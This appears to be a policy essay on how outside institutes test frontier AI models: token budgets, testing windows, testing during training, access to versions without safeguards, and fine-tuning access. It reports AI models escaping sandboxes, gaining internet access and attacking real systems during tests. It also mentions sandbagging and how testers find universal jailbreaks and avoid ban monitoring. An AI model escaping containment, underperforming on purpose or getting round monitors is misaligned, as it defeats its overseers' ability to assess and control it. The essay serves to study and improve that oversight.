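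The best evidence on weak elicitation is from UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which appeared at the start of July 2026, judging by the date of MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It is about test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, which researchers measure in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Testers normally limit the number of tokens and mark the task as failed when the model reaches the limit.

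The researchers gave frontier models budgets ranging from low to very high on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. They measured the models' success rates, reliability and token use, and the difficulty of the tasks they completed. If a model's score was still rising when its budget ran out, the score was only a lower bound on its ability.

Scores often kept rising with larger token budgets. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved results on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. On the healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra compute helps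 most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack.

A token limit affects results on long tasks most. The researchers compared 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks and found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The institute's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

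The token limit has a large effect on headline results. For the leading models, the length of hacking task they could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so over the past year the trend in ability was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A low limit can therefore make models look weaker and slower to improve. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

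The same short test misses more of what a model can do as models improve. Short tests were less of a problem a few years ago because many older models got stuck early, so extra budget mostly led to more failed attempts, as UK AISI explained in March 2026 when it published its first results on the subject.

The study limited tokens, not days, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of a short access window. An institute with enough money can run thousands of tasks at once and use a great many tokens in an afternoon, but it can't finish one long attempt faster by running copies of it. Suppose a model reads and writes a total of 1,000 tokens a second. An attempt of 50 million tokens then takes about 14 hours, which fits into most windows. In another group's test, where models had to rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. At the same speed, that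 many would take more than 11 days, which is longer than the window in the 10-day example, and a fault near the end could mean starting again.

For ordinary tests, money can be a tighter limit than time. UK AISI says the most informative evaluations may be expensive, and it is looking for ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. If that works, testers could learn more in a short testing period.

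### Thirty days at most, or twenty working days at least

Two official documents now give a figure for testing time. One, the US executive order of 2 June 2026, sets an access period of up to 30 days. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes how this should work. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered". The developer of a covered model can then offer access.

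The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. A developer who gives the government two days, or none, breaks no rule, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. The threshold also depends on cyber abilities, so a model whose main danger is in biology could fall below it and have no testing time set aside under the order.

The other document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), on general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers who sign it agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most of the large-scale risks it covers. Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate time on the same terms. Developers can skip outside evaluation mainly when a model is about as safe as one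 already assessed, but also when they searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, though it is meant to help companies comply with binding EU law. It does not require the outside evaluator to be a government body, so a signatory could probably satisfy it by giving a private tester four weeks, even if it gave UK AISI less.

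Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American order's maximum is about the same as the European Code's minimum of 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate in most cases. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that miclchen quotes, also sets 20 business days for "substantially novel systems".

Of the dated windows in the table, only METR's with GPT-5 reaches the Code's figure of 20 working days. It ran for exactly 20 weekdays, from 10 July to the day before release, though METR tested for only about three weeks of that time. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the Code's figure. That comparison is a little unfair to UK AISI, because the Code ties the time to the risk and to how new the method is, and the institute had tested for research sabotage before. The comparison is fairer to Apollo, which needed new experiments and had at most 12 calendar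 days.

### What a longer wait would cost

Developers have reasons to keep the window short. If one company waits and its rivals don't, it can lose customers to a weaker model that came out first. Its customers also have to wait, and Levi and colleagues advise them to prepare for delays. The wait is also long compared with the time between releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a separate 30-day wait would have taken up about two-fifths of that time.

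Longer testing can also reduce safety by delaying a model that hospitals, banks and utilities could use to find and repair security flaws in their systems. The executive order is meant to get such models to them. Longer access for outsiders also creates more chances for an unreleased model to leak. Under the European Code, developers are to take this risk into account when they give evaluators deeper access.

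But most of these drawbacks come from adding the testing window to the end of the schedule, and it can start earlier. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training. An institute could start on one of those, finish its set-up and work alongside the company's own staff. This would add usable days without delaying the launch, but the institute would still need time with the finished model. (Whether its findings could still affect the launch is a separate question.) Developers can also save testers time by helping with set-up. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on running GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding software.

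Competition is a better argument for a common minimum testing period than for short ones. If every leading developer had to allow 20 business days for testing, none would fall behind the others because of it. Voluntary access can't guarantee that they all allow this much time, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Still, the companies that give UK AISI and CAISI early access compete mainly with one another.

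The developers' case is most convincing for small updates, where a month of testing might find little new, and much less convincing as a defence of giving testers three days with a major model. To give UK AISI ten working days with Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have needed to send the snapshot seven working days earlier or, if no usable snapshot existed by then, launch about a week and a half later.

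## How early did testing start, and could it still change the release?

Thirty days of access to a model are more useful to an institute during training than just before launch. If testers learn during training that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, the developer can still change the training, guard the model more closely or keep it from most of its staff. If they learn this after the model is finished and the launch date is set, the developer can add filters or offer the model to fewer customers, but retraining it would probably delay the launch.

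### What a finding can still change

An institute could first get access to a model during training, before the developer's staff use it, before a limited release to chosen customers, or before general release. The later it starts testing, the fewer ways the developer has to respond to the results.

| Testing starts | A finding can still change | Too late to affect |
|---|---|---|
| During training | How the developer trains the model, whether training continues, security against theft | Anything the model has already done in training |
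| Before staff use | Which staff get the model, which systems it can reach, how closely the company monitors it | Training choices, unless the developer is willing to retrain |
| Before a limited release | Safeguards, the choice of customers | Misuse or accidents during staff use |
| Before general release | Safeguards, the launch date, whether to launch at all | Misuse or accidents among the first customers |

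Some developers have rules for acting on early findings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' own policies, lists testing during training and conditions for halting development as common elements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. So if an institute warned OpenAI during training and OpenAI agreed, the company would already have a rule for what to do next.

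OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released the model two days later. It had judged earlier that Astra might meet that threshold. Outside testers who had the model by then could have attacked the new safeguards while OpenAI was still building them. Testers who started on the day of the announcement would have had two days to test the model before its release.

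An early start matters most for the most dangerous models, because they take the longest to test. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a tiered system, still a work in progress, in which worrying results in quick tests lead to slower ones. The automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If they suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as finding new ways to attack the model. Full expert red-teaming and human uplift studies come last and can take several weeks. If each tier waits for the one before, two to four weeks will pass before the deepest tests begin. An institute that starts a month before launch could therefore run out of time to finish testing a dangerous model.

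### The risks that come before release

Developers use their best models internally before anyone else gets them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this period at weeks or months and reports that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. The American executive order provides for at most 30 days of early access. If an institute had received the model 30 days before the announcement, Anthropic's staff would already have had it for at least 12 days.

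METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a model only staff can use still puts other people at risk. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but METR thought powerful AI models were more like dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone makes a product from them. A thief could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. Even during training, a model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

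METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A developer can end customers' misuse of a model by withdrawing it, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. METR still considered testing before release probably necessary, and listed its own past work and UK AISI's among the efforts that had focused on it. But it wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities "before widespread internal usage" at the latest. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies should govern internal use, also recommends testing a model for scheming, or secretly working against its developer, before staff get access to it.

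The concern that testing just before launch could come too late was mostly hypothetical in early 2025, but by late 2026 there was an actual case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A test just before launch would have come too late to prevent that access. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the barriers around its training systems. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (sealed-off computers simulated in software) and new routes to the internet.

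UK AISI now takes a similar view of the timing. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. It offered to help the industry develop better practices but did not seek to impose requirements. The institute had recognised the case for earlier testing two years before, when it wrote that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a model's life.

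UK AISI's main work has been slower to change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that the institute's operating model still centres on access before deployment. The following day, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is insufficient controls on training and on internal use before release. Another is that UK AISI has no legal power to get access to models, so it can ask for a model during training but can't insist.

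"Before release" is also a poor marker for models available only to selected customers, like Mythos Preview, or to nobody outside the developer. The unreleased models in NIST's count of CAISI's evaluations have no access window unless their developers release them, but they may still matter a great deal. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to foreign spies.

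### Checks at earlier points

Under rules OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use by staff, and another before external release. OpenAI had gone further in September in its draft guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

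These reviews provide natural deadlines for outside testing. An institute that delivers its findings before OpenAI's staff start using a model can influence a decision the company has yet to make. But these are OpenAI's own reviews, so they help an institute only if the company gives it access beforehand.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting earlier checks into law. One proposal would place evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, so they could follow a model through training instead of waiting for the developer to send it. Another would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

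Amodei's wait would come before one kind of internal use, while the American executive order and most of the dated access windows count back from a release. Its 60 days include more than 40 working days, over twice the European Code's example of 20. Anthropic is already trying a shorter version, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. That is ten working days, compared with the three that UK AISI had with Opus 4.6. A wait helps an institute only if the institute has the model during that time.

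In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, a two- or three-month wait is far too short to solve the underlying problem, though it could be long enough for a careful set of tests.

Evaluators have already begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI announced its first four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None is a government institute, so outside scrutiny of OpenAI's models could start much earlier without any change in UK AISI's or CAISI's numbers.

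Anthropic had hosted a trial of such work by May 2026. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside the company trying to work out how a hostile version of Claude could run there without permission. Someone testing a finished model from outside would struggle to answer that question, because the answer depends on the company's computers and monitoring as well as the model.

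### Do early results carry over?

Developers can object that a model may change a lot between an early checkpoint and release, so an alarming result from March could be out of date by May. OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. An institute would mislead people if it published an alarming early result as a finding about the released model, but relying on a reassuring early result would be a worse mistake.

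How serious this is depends on what the testers measured. Further training usually makes a model more capable, so if a checkpoint can already break into a well-defended network, the finished model probably can too. If the checkpoint fails, the finished model may still succeed, so testers would need to repeat the test. Training can also make a model worse at some tasks, so an ability found early may not always last.

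Results on safeguards carry over much less well because developers often add filters and monitors late. OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 after UK AISI had tested it. A test of whether customers can get round the safeguards has to use the final version, or something very close to it.

Results on a model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives people or sabotages work, probably fall somewhere in between. Developers use the last part of training partly to change this behaviour. UK AISI's conclusions about its early snapshot of Opus 4.6 seemed to carry over, but the institute tested that snapshot only shortly before launch, so this is weak evidence about checkpoints from months earlier.

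The objection is a strong reason not to stop after testing early, but a much weaker reason not to test early at all, because predicting how the released model will behave is not the only reason to test a checkpoint. If hundreds of employees are using that checkpoint to write code and run experiments, its behaviour affects the risk inside the company, even if a later version will be safer.

Repeated testing uses up scarce staff. An institute that ran its full set of tests on five checkpoints of each model would have to skip some models, and some of the checkpoints would come from projects that the developer later abandoned. UK AISI's 2024 proposal partly deals with this by testing during training only when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, which leaves out most checkpoints. Developers could also share records they already keep. According to *How we measure alignment*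 (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and an institute could read some of those records without running new tests.

### Which date to record

The most useful date to count from is the day the developer first lets staff use the model widely for ordinary work. An indicator could then record the institute's head start:

head start = date wide staff use begins − date the institute first gets the model

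For example, a developer gives a model to its staff on 1 March, to selected customers on 12 April and to the public on 1 June. An institute gets the model on 2 April and starts testing. The institute can truthfully report that it had access 60 days before general release, or 10 days before the first customers. Its head start over internal use is minus 32 days, because staff had the model first.

This date is more practical than the release date. It exists even for models that the developer never sells, and a developer can't improve the figure by delaying the public launch after customers already have the model. The date also matches the latest point at which METR thought developers should test for dangerous abilities.

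The date of internal deployment is harder to establish than the launch date, because staff use often grows gradually and a company could describe months of ordinary work as testing. A workable rule might be to use the first day on which employees outside the teams that train and test the model can use it for their own jobs. OpenAI's review before internal deployment should produce a record of roughly that date. Outsiders would still depend on the developer to disclose it, whereas anyone can look up a launch date.

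The head start can't replace the release date entirely, since release is when customers can begin to misuse a model and when its safeguards are exposed to the public. An early first date also doesn't prove that anyone tested the finished product. If the institute in the example had received a checkpoint in February and never saw another, it would have a good head start but no evidence about the safeguards that customers got in April. It would also need to record the date it received the version that the developer released.

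## Did testers see the model without its safeguards?

An institute can receive the released version of a model early enough to test it and still badly misjudge its abilities, because that version refuses many of the tasks that testers use to measure danger. When the model refuses a task, testers learn that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have done the task.

Testers therefore need both a pre-mitigation version, to measure what a model can do, and the release version, to check whether the safeguards hold.

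### Why one version is not enough

Suppose an institute gives 100 harmful tasks to a model with its safeguards on. The model refuses 60 and solves 30 of the remaining 40. The institute then gives the same tasks to the pre-mitigation version, which solves 75. A report based only on the safeguarded model would understate its ability by 60%, giving 30 tasks instead of 75.

Testers who have only the safeguarded version can try excluding the refused tasks from the score. In this example, that gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. This matches the true score only because the pre-mitigation version happened to solve the same share of the refused tasks, 45 of 60. Models don't refuse at random. If the refused tasks are also the hardest ones, the model might be able to solve only 20 of the 60, and its true score would be 50 out of 100. Testers can't tell which case they are in from the safeguarded model's results.

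According to OpenAI, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biology filters around the model switched off, but the model itself still refused many requests. After correcting for refusals in one set of multi-step biology tasks, SecureBio found GPT-5.5 about level with models already released, though the high refusal rate limited the analysis.

The abilities of an unsafeguarded version matter even if no customer will ever use it, because determined attackers can get close to those abilities. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its refusals by training it further. In the example, 30 is roughly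 what a casual user could get from the model, and 75 is what a skilled attacker might approach.

Testing only the pre-mitigation version leads to the opposite mistake. Anyone who read only Anthropic's result for Claude Mythos 5.1 would greatly overestimate what a member of the public could do with Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more filters around it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos built full working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, starting from known crashes in part of the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable's safeguards and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, though in four sessions it did obtain a working attack with help from a second, weaker model. The two sets of tasks differed, so the gap between the results doesn't measure how much the safeguards achieve.

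Safeguard testers also need access to the unsafeguarded version, because a jailbreak can get a model to answer but make its answers worse. In the example, the unsafeguarded version solves 75 of the 100 tasks. If a jailbroken model solved 70, the attacker would have kept almost all of the model's ability. If it solved 35, the attacker would have got past the refusals but lost more than half of that ability. Testers can distinguish these outcomes only if they know the unsafeguarded version's score.

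They also need to record how hard the safeguards were to bypass. The AI Security Institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Both would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but an institute expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and over 7 hours for the newer one.

### What "without safeguards" can mean

Developers build safeguards in layers. They train the model to refuse prohibited requests, and they ban accounts that keep making them. They also run separate programs, often called classifiers, that can block requests and answers. A developer can remove one layer for testers and leave the others in place. SecureBio, for example, found that the model kept refusing even with the classifiers off.

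Besides Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic has a "helpful-only" variant of the same model that was not trained to refuse requests. It used this variant to test for influence campaigns.

The labels for these versions can mislead. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but when Anthropic sent the model harmful requests without the extra production safeguards, about 95% of its responses were harmless. An institute that tested Mythos could truthfully report that it had a version with fewer safeguards, but that version might still refuse much of a biology test.

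Tests of a helpful-only version show only approximately what the released model can do, because the two were trained differently and one may be somewhat better at a task for reasons unrelated to refusals. The comparison is most reliable when both versions come from about the same point in development.

### What the institutes received

The official statements about this are vague. NIST says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, but it doesn't give a number or name a developer. "Frequently" could mean nearly every model or about half of them. The AI Security Institute wrote in its trends report that "in some cases" it had checkpoints before release or with different safeguards from the public version. Those safeguards could have been weaker, or just earlier drafts.

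Developers have disclosed more about particular releases. OpenAI described its access arrangements for o3 in a survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The fullest company accounts are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both from 12 September 2025. For Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports that UK AISI ran simulated network attacks. Onyx Digital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which draws on the model's system card, adds that the institute used an early checkpoint.

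| Release | Institute | What the developer is known to have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3 | Both | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; for UK AISI, also an early version of the safeguards; no mention of reduced refusals (Future of Life Institute) |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Helpful-only variants and prototype safeguards (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic: models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both | Versions from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, not matched to particular releases (Anthropic) |
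| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Both | A checkpoint representing the launch version and another with reduced refusals (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | "Early access" for cyber tests; level of safeguards not stated with the results (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI | Early checkpoint; level of safeguards unclear (Onyx Digital) |

GPT-5.5 has the clearest record. CAISI had both the launch version and a version with reduced refusals for its biology and cyber tests, and UK AISI had both for its cyber tests. When CAISI's experts probed the model's hacking ability, they used the launch version and switched to the other when it refused. This kept their tests close to the real product without losing tasks to refusals. OpenAI also reports that CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological abilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, so CAISI must have had results for that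 older version. However, OpenAI's account of its 2025 work with the two institutes lists helpful-only models only for UK AISI.

Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then made a late change to the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check it because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration fault. So even with both versions, UK AISI had a good measurement of the model's ability but an out-of-date measurement of its safeguards.

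It's unclear how to interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber results. The model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Refusals can't have stopped GPT-5.6 very often. But if UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals and GPT-5.6 with the usual ones, the real improvement could be larger than these scores suggest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested among the things that frontier assessments increasingly need to disclose, and a model's name doesn't identify that system when the model exists in several versions.

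The records for other models are less specific. Anthropic's 5.1 system card describes a general practice of engaging outside evaluators to test versions with "harmlessness training, without it, or both", but not what any one institute received. NIST's statement in the announcement of Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI doesn't establish which version of any Gemini model CAISI had.

### What safeguard testers need besides the model

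A tester with an ordinary account can attack a model's safeguards, but when an attempt fails, the tester often won't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes a good deal of extra help with this. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and NIST (2025) confirms that CAISI took part.

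Testers first need a description of the safeguards and the rules they enforce. Anthropic gave the institutes details of how its safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, and specific lists of prohibited requests. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. Without the rules, testers can't be sure what counts as a failure, because a model that answers a permitted question has not been jailbroken. For example, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but Anthropic concluded that in one of them the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows.

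Seeing the monitors' outputs also helps testers. Anthropic gave testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close a request had come to being blocked. OpenAI let UK AISI read the written reasoning of its monitors, which are AI models. This access saves time and can reveal when a monitor correctly blocked a request but for the wrong reason, and so might miss the next harmful one.

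Testers need protection from account bans as well. A developer would normally ban someone who repeatedly asked for help with biological weapons, so OpenAI switched off bans for UK AISI. The monitors could still flag suspicious requests, and testers could use those flags to estimate how an ordinary attacker would have fared. For instance, if developing an attack triggered 200 flags and the developer banned accounts after 10, an attacker would need about 20 accounts. UK AISI found that by the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI concluded that it would probably catch and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready.

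Finally, testers need to examine safeguards one layer at a time. If an outer filter blocks every attempt, they learn nothing about the layers behind it, which matter if someone later gets past the filter. OpenAI turned off selected safeguards during testing and built special configurations in response to UK AISI's findings. Anthropic let testers start with an unprotected model and work up to better-protected ones.

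This help takes up the developer's staff time. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic reports that the institutes found several kinds of weakness in its classifiers, including some that allowed universal jailbreaks. An institute that had a model for the same number of days without this help would probably find much less.

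Some of these conditions make the tests less realistic. OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have the inside information or the exemption from bans, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder to discover without them. So a jailbreak that takes an institute six hours might take an outsider weeks. But an institute has a small team and often only a few days, while outsiders can keep attacking a model for as long as it is on sale. Details of the safeguards may also leak. Inside information partly makes up for the institute's lack of time, so it is probably most valuable when access is brief.

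The time an expert needed to break a model's safeguards is hard to interpret without knowing what help the expert had. OpenAI reports six hours for GPT-5.5 but doesn't say alongside that figure whether UK AISI could see the monitors' reasoning or was exempt from bans. Six hours could reflect fairly strong safeguards if the testers had both, but it would be much more worrying if they had only an ordinary account.

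### Security reasons for holding versions back

Developers have good reasons to be careful with unsafeguarded models and with information about safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who stole a tester's login to such a version would get more dangerous help than an ordinary customer could. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report on GPT-5.6, partly because attackers could use details in the full report.

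Accidents are another concern. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's classifiers, targeted real software developers during a UK AISI test in the summer of 2026. A person rejected the code the model submitted, and investigators found no harm, according to Ticong. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

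Claude models had also broken into real systems during other cyber tests that year. Anthropic reviewed those incidents and wrote that the safeguards on its production models would have added a layer of defence that the tests lacked. Testing pre-mitigation versions therefore carries a risk, especially in hacking tests, where testers instruct the model to attack a target and need to be sure that the target is not a real system.

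Testers can reduce these risks and still use the pre-mitigation version. UK AISI generally tests models through an API, a connection that lets its software send requests to the developer's computers, so the weights don't have to leave the company. The developer can limit access to named staff, record everything they do and end their access when the test is over. A stolen login would still be dangerous, but for a shorter time, and the developer could monitor its use.

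CAISI's agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings. There, only people with security clearance can use the model, and experts from other agencies can use secret knowledge of weapons or cyber attacks that they couldn't enter into an ordinary commercial system. Classified networks are usually cut off from the public internet, which would make it harder for a model to reach a real target by mistake. But setting up a model there may use up some of the access window, and the public will probably learn less about the results.

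Developers already share less restricted models with outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. If Anthropic can vet a private company for this, it could presumably vet a government institute too. This argument is weaker for helpful-only versions, which refuse less than Mythos does. But OpenAI gave both institutes a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, even though it rated the model "High", its second-highest danger level, in biology and cybersecurity.

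The security concerns seem to justify strict conditions on pre-mitigation versions, but not a general refusal to supply them. After an accident like the one with Mythos 5, a pause is reasonable until the institute and the developer have fixed the containment. The institute could still test the safeguards on the public version during the pause, since the developer would be about to release that version to everyone anyway.

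## Could testers fine-tune the model or look inside it?

A model with its safeguards removed may still do worse in a test than it would after a little extra training. Testers can't measure that gap if they can only send the model questions and read its answers. They need to train the model themselves or examine what happens inside it.

### From questions to weights

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something, because testers only have to get it to succeed once. It is much less useful for showing that a model can't do something. Fine-tuning the model or looking inside it helps testers find out why it failed and whether someone else could make it succeed.

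| Tool | What testers can do | What they can now ask |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Send inputs and read outputs | Can we get the model to do this? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to write each word | How close was it to a different answer? |
| Full written reasoning | Read the model's working before its answer | Did it lack the ability, or did it refuse or hold back? |
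| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train the model on their own examples | What could it do after a little more training? |
| Internal activity | Measure and alter the calculations inside the model | Is there a warning sign that never appears in its text? |
| Weights | Run and change the whole model on their own computers | What could someone do with a stolen or published copy? |

Seeing a model's output probabilities mainly saves testers time. A language model writes one token at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose a model chooses a harmful option in a multiple-choice test once in 1,000 tries. Testers who see only its answers need thousands of tries to be fairly sure of catching it, while testers who see the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after a single try. This works less well on long tasks, where a model can reach the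 same harmful act by too many routes for testers to add up their probabilities. Still, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such access could partly make up for a short testing period.

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it was able to answer a question but withheld the answer. This reasoning is only a clue, because a model can underperform without writing that it is doing so.

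Looking inside the model takes more specialised work. As a model runs, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. Researchers can train a "probe", a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, such as one that appears when the model writes something false. They can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the model would alter the output. Testers can use gradients to search for a jailbreak systematically instead of by trial and error.

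Testers who hold the weights can do all of this without the developer watching, and can carry on after the developer withdraws the model.

### What fine-tuning measures

To fine-tune a model, testers start with some tasks and good answers. Training software compares the model's output with each good answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely, often going over the same examples many times. If testers have no good answers but can recognise one, they can use reinforcement learning instead. They then test the trained model on new tasks of the same kind. The AI Security Institute uses one set of tasks to bring out an ability and a separate set for scoring, because a model that has already seen the test will look more capable than it is.

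Testers can fine-tune a model without the developer handing over the weights. They upload their examples, the developer's computers do the training, and the testers then test the resulting model. OpenAI opened a service like this to its customers in 2023.

The result is an estimate of what a determined misuser could achieve. It matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer can't recall them afterwards or stop anyone from retraining the model. In August 2025, OpenAI ran this kind of test itself on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with web browsing, at biology tasks related to creating threats. Even then, it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was already available and that the company rated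 below its "High" danger level in biology. This is reassuring, but outsiders have to trust that OpenAI tried as hard as an attacker would.

The case for letting testers fine-tune a closed model is a little weaker, because someone who wanted to misuse it would have to steal the weights first or use a customer fine-tuning service in which the developer can screen the examples. But a theft would be worse if the model were easy to retrain.

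### Putting back what a developer took out

Some developers try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, researchers from UK AISI and several other organisations published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which reports how well this holds up in models trained on sequences of amino acids instead of text. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

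The filter worked moderately well. Filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. The gap widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Much of the loss in performance was on a single viral family, the retroviruses.

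The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning the smaller models cost less. To do this for the same cost, a misuser would need to have the missing data already. The models were also far smaller than a frontier chatbot. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the filter as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable" against fine-tuning.

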